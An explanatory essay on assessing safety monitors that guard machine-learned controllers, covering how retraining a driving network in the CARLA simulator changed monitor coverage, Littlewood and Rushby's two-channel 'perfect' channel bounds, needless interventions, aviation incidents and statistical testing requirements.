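A monitor usually handles some dangers better than others. Its coverage is an average over the dangers that a particular network creates, so retraining the network can change the coverage even if the monitor stays the same.

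Suppose a monitor and backup prevent 95% of crashes into vehicles ahead but only 20% of crashes with vehicles coming from the side. The table gives invented figures per million kilometres.

| Network | Dangers ahead | Dangers from the side | Coverage | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| Retrained, better ahead | 10 | 10 | 57.5% | 8.5 |
| Retrained, better ahead but worse at the side | 10 | 20 | 45% | 16.5 |

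If retraining only removes dangers ahead, the car becomes safer, but by much less than the old coverage of 87.5% suggests. Engineers who still assumed that coverage would predict 2.5 accidents, when the car would actually have 8.5. If retraining also doubles the dangers from the side, the car has 32% more accidents than before retraining, even though the network creates 70% fewer dangers in total.

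If the monitor handles each kind of danger as well as before, accidents can rise only if some kind of danger becomes more frequent. Engineers can't rule this out by checking that the network has improved overall, because training can make a network better at one task and worse at another.

### Five stages of one driving network

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the CARLA simulator. A single network turned sensor data into driving commands, and they saved a copy at five stages of training. The monitor, a conventional program with its own lidar, compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if the distance was too short.

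The researchers planned a trip from each of 150 starting points through 15 other places chosen at random. They combined each trip with four traffic settings and four random seeds, which made 2,400 scenarios. The default setting had 15 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and the other settings doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. All five networks drove every scenario.

Each network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed its recorded commands with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Coverage was the share of crashes that this braking prevented. If the monitor had been allowed to brake throughout the trip, a needless stop could have changed the car's timing so that the dangerous situation never arose.

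| Training stage | Default: crashes per km, no monitor | Default: coverage | Default: crashes per km, with monitor | Double vehicles: crashes per km, no monitor | Double vehicles: coverage | Double vehicles: crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
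| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The monitor made every network safer. But between stages 2 and 5 in default traffic, the network's own crash rate fell by 42% while the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%, so the two together were no safer. With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 network crashed 26% less than the stage 2 network without the monitor but 18% more with it, because the monitor could correct a larger share of the stage 2 network's mistakes.

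With the monitor, stage 5 had a higher crash rate than stage 2 in all four settings. The difference was 4% in default traffic, which could come from rounding in the published figures, but 14% to 18% in the other settings. Averaged over the four settings, the rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per km. Assuming constant coverage, one would have predicted a fall to 0.107, which is 39% below the true rate.

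A single score for the monitor would hide this. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures: the safety a monitor adds, the danger that remains and how much the monitor reduces the system's performance. In the setting with twice as many vehicles, the monitor prevented about 0.52 crashes per km at stage 2 and 0.31 at stage 5. The crashes that remained, which are what matters to people on the road, rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per km.

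### How far the result carries over

The best of these networks, driving alone, still crashed about once every 3.4 km. Terrosi and colleagues used immature networks because they needed many crashes to count, and they don't offer their figures as estimates for real cars. They also followed only one network through training, so the study shows that retraining can have this effect but not how often it does. A safety argument therefore can't just assume that retraining won't have this effect.

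The monitor also could not cause a crash in this experiment, because the researchers ignored any alarm that came more than two seconds before a crash. The monitor raised needless alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, depending on the network and the traffic. At ten steps a second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. A real car that braked that often would be dangerous to follow. Terrosi and colleagues add that a better network may learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that make the monitor brake, so retraining could also increase this danger.

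Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a mature driving system. Measuring coverage on real roads is harder, because once the monitor stops the car, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that engineers have to reconstruct that outcome from recorded data. They may also have to model how other drivers would have reacted, so the coverage estimate depends partly on the model.

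The records must also distinguish missed dangers from needless interventions. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two misses and two needless interventions, so it is right 99.992% of the time. But if only 20 of those decisions required an intervention, the monitor missed one danger in ten. If the log recorded only "four failures", the monitor could have missed anywhere from none to four of the 20 dangers, giving a detection rate between 80% and 100%. Salako and Muhammad show that even assessors who try to interpret such coarse data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

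### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply probabilities that avoids the problem with coverage. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its probability of failing on demand had to be no more than one in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have no design faults.

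Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it operates. They replace the simple channel's failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect simple channel never fails. The system can therefore fail only if the simple channel is imperfect and the complex channel fails.
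3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
4. The simple channel either has a fault or does not, whatever demand arrives. Knowing that it has one therefore says nothing about whether the complex channel will fail on this particular demand.
5. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

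If channel A fails on one demand in 1,000 (p_A) and the probability that channel B has any fault is one in 100 (p_B), the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. These probabilities can be multiplied because whether channel B has a fault doesn't depend on how hard the situation is. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be wrong, since a hard situation can make both channels fail together.

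This bound of one in 100,000 is an average over possible designs. One way to interpret p_B is to imagine many simple channels from equally careful projects, of which one in 100 has a fault. Any particular design is either perfect or not, and every copy of it is the same. So there is a 99% chance that the design never fails in this way, and a 1% chance that every copy in service fails on up to one demand in 1,000. A regulator might reasonably worry more about that 1% than the average suggests.

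An important advantage of pairing a network with a monitor is that p_B depends only on the monitor. A perfect monitor catches every dangerous failure of any network, so retraining changes only p_A. Bloomfield and Rushby write that guarded architectures can give strong assurance with only weak assumptions about the AI. That is true of a guard that is probably perfect, but not of one with known gaps. The lidar monitor in CARLA failed to prevent at least 24% of each network's crashes, so it is known to be imperfect. Its p_B is therefore 1, and multiplying p_A by it gives no reduction.

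A monitor that keeps a drone inside a fixed block of airspace could plausibly be perfect, but one that detects pedestrians could not, because how well its sensors represent the road varies with the situation. Littlewood and Rushby say engineers should measure this match between the monitored property and the real danger as reliability, not perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but a pedestrian detector would fall far short of that too.

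A change to the vehicle can also make a sound monitor imperfect. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) studied a learned controller with a shield, a monitor that overrides unsafe commands. When the simulated vehicle became heavier or its brakes weaker, the shield's outdated assumptions allowed collisions. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions in every configuration tested, although the updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Also retraining the controller improved its performance in some configurations and made little difference in others. Engineers therefore have to review the monitor after a change to the brakes or the load, even if they have not retrained the controller.

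### Evidence that a channel is perfect

Assessors have to judge p_B from how engineers built and checked the channel. They can't measure it by counting failures, because a single failure would prove the channel imperfect. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a very simple design, a formal specification, a machine-checked proof and failure-free testing are good evidence. The proof may still rest on a wrong specification or a faulty tool, and it may not cover the sensors and actuators. Littlewood and Rushby suggested that values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible, but admitted that nobody yet had experience of estimating p_B.

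The two channels may also share a mistaken requirement or a faulty part. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such causes and assume that the system certainly fails if one is present. The bound becomes approximately

C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failure. With the earlier figures, the total is about two in 100,000. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 would cut the product to one in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about one in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, engineers gain more by checking the requirements and shared parts than by improving either channel.

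Another approach is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose assessors are 95% confident that the complex channel fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that the probability of the simple channel being imperfect is below one in 10,000. They can then be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The remaining doubt, up to 15%, is large for a system that could kill people.

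### Adding the needless interventions

A monitor that almost never misses a danger may still intervene when there is none, and the harm from needless switching belongs in the total. Littlewood and Rushby therefore estimate two rates for a monitored system. If we leave out causes that the channels share, the bounds are:

- **Missed dangers:** the network's rate of dangerous failure × the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching them.
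- **Needless interventions:** the rate at which an imperfect monitor raises false alarms × the probability that it is imperfect in this way.

The total risk is the rate of missed dangers times the harm of each, plus the rate of needless interventions times the harm of each. Suppose the network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect at catching such failures. Missed dangers then occur at most once in 10 million hours. Suppose also that an imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, and that the chance of this kind of imperfection is also one in 1,000. Needless interventions then occur at most once in a million hours. This bound is ten times the bound on missed dangers, and retraining the network does not lower it.

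A monitor can also do harm while meeting its specification. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40° per second as physically implausible and the data as faulty. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the main instrument displays the pilots needed for the recovery.

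Suppressing false alarms can also make a system miss real failures. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would instead have monitored how fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of a false alarm.

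### Testing the whole system

Direct testing needs no assumption about coverage or perfection. If a system handles n independent, realistic demands without failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its probability of failure per demand is below about 3/n. Showing a probability below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 demands without failure, and showing one below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible down to about one in 10,000. The test must include each kind of demand in the same proportion as in service, and engineers need a reliable way to tell whether each response was right.

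With a possibly perfect monitor, engineers could therefore test the network on 3,000 demands and combine the result with the evidence for the monitor to claim one failure in 100,000 demands, provided that shared causes of failure are rare enough. After retraining, they would repeat only the 3,000-demand test. Without the evidence for the monitor, they would have to test the network and monitor together on 300,000 demands, and again after every retraining. Terrosi and colleagues likewise conclude that each change to the network requires a new assessment of the whole architecture.

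Road testing has the same difficulty on a larger scale. To show that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, engineers would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. That would take 100 cars nearly 14 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Lorenzo Strigini points out that this kind of calculation is also valid only if the car and its use do not change. A manufacturer that retrains its network every month would therefore never finish the test.

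Some of the old evidence may still count. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues) uses an old system's record to support cautious claims about a replacement that engineers think is better. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. The argument depends on good grounds for believing that the new version is an improvement. The CARLA results show that those grounds must concern the whole car, because a network that drives better alone can still make the car less safe.

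Engineers can also combine tests with other kinds of verification to support a stronger claim. How to do this in a statistically principled way is an open question, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Littlewood and Rushby's formula provides a way only where one channel is simple enough to be perfect.

### From an aircraft's safety target to a network's error rate

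Engineers can also start with the accident rate they will accept and calculate how good the network has to be. Aircraft engineers already do this for hardware, but they normally give software only an assurance level. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends the hardware method to a network that recognises "No Entry" signs at an airport and warns the pilots if they taxi towards a restricted area:

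1. The safety assessment rates a missing or false warning as minor, because the pilots are still watching for signs themselves. Such a failure may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. After allowing for other causes, flight length and the average of two signs per flight, the network and its processing may fail to confirm a sign with a probability of two in 10,000.
3. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so it takes seven misses to cause a failure.
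4. If misses are independent, the system meets the target as long as the network misses the sign in no more than about 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

If the miss rate were exactly 10%, seven or more misses in 12 images would occur in about one in 20,000 approaches, a quarter of the rate the target allows. Pai also calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent images to check the network's error rate closely enough.

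However, as with the stop signs in Hawkins's example, misses in consecutive images are not independent. A network that missed one sign in ten completely could still meet the 10% requirement but would fail 500 times as often as the target allows. Pai acknowledges the problem but argues that engineers may assume independence when they set requirements if they do not rely on it when they verify the system.

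The requirement for individual images is therefore useful during development but can't establish that the system is safe. Pai's separate limit of two missed signs in 10,000 directly addresses safety, but verifying it by testing alone would take about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a failure. Pai also leaves false detections for later work, so the present requirements don't limit needless warnings.

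Pai's example has no monitor. If engineers added one that caught 90% of the missed signs, the network could miss ten times as many and the system would still meet its target. They would have to measure that 90% with the network they intended to install, and again whenever they retrained the network.
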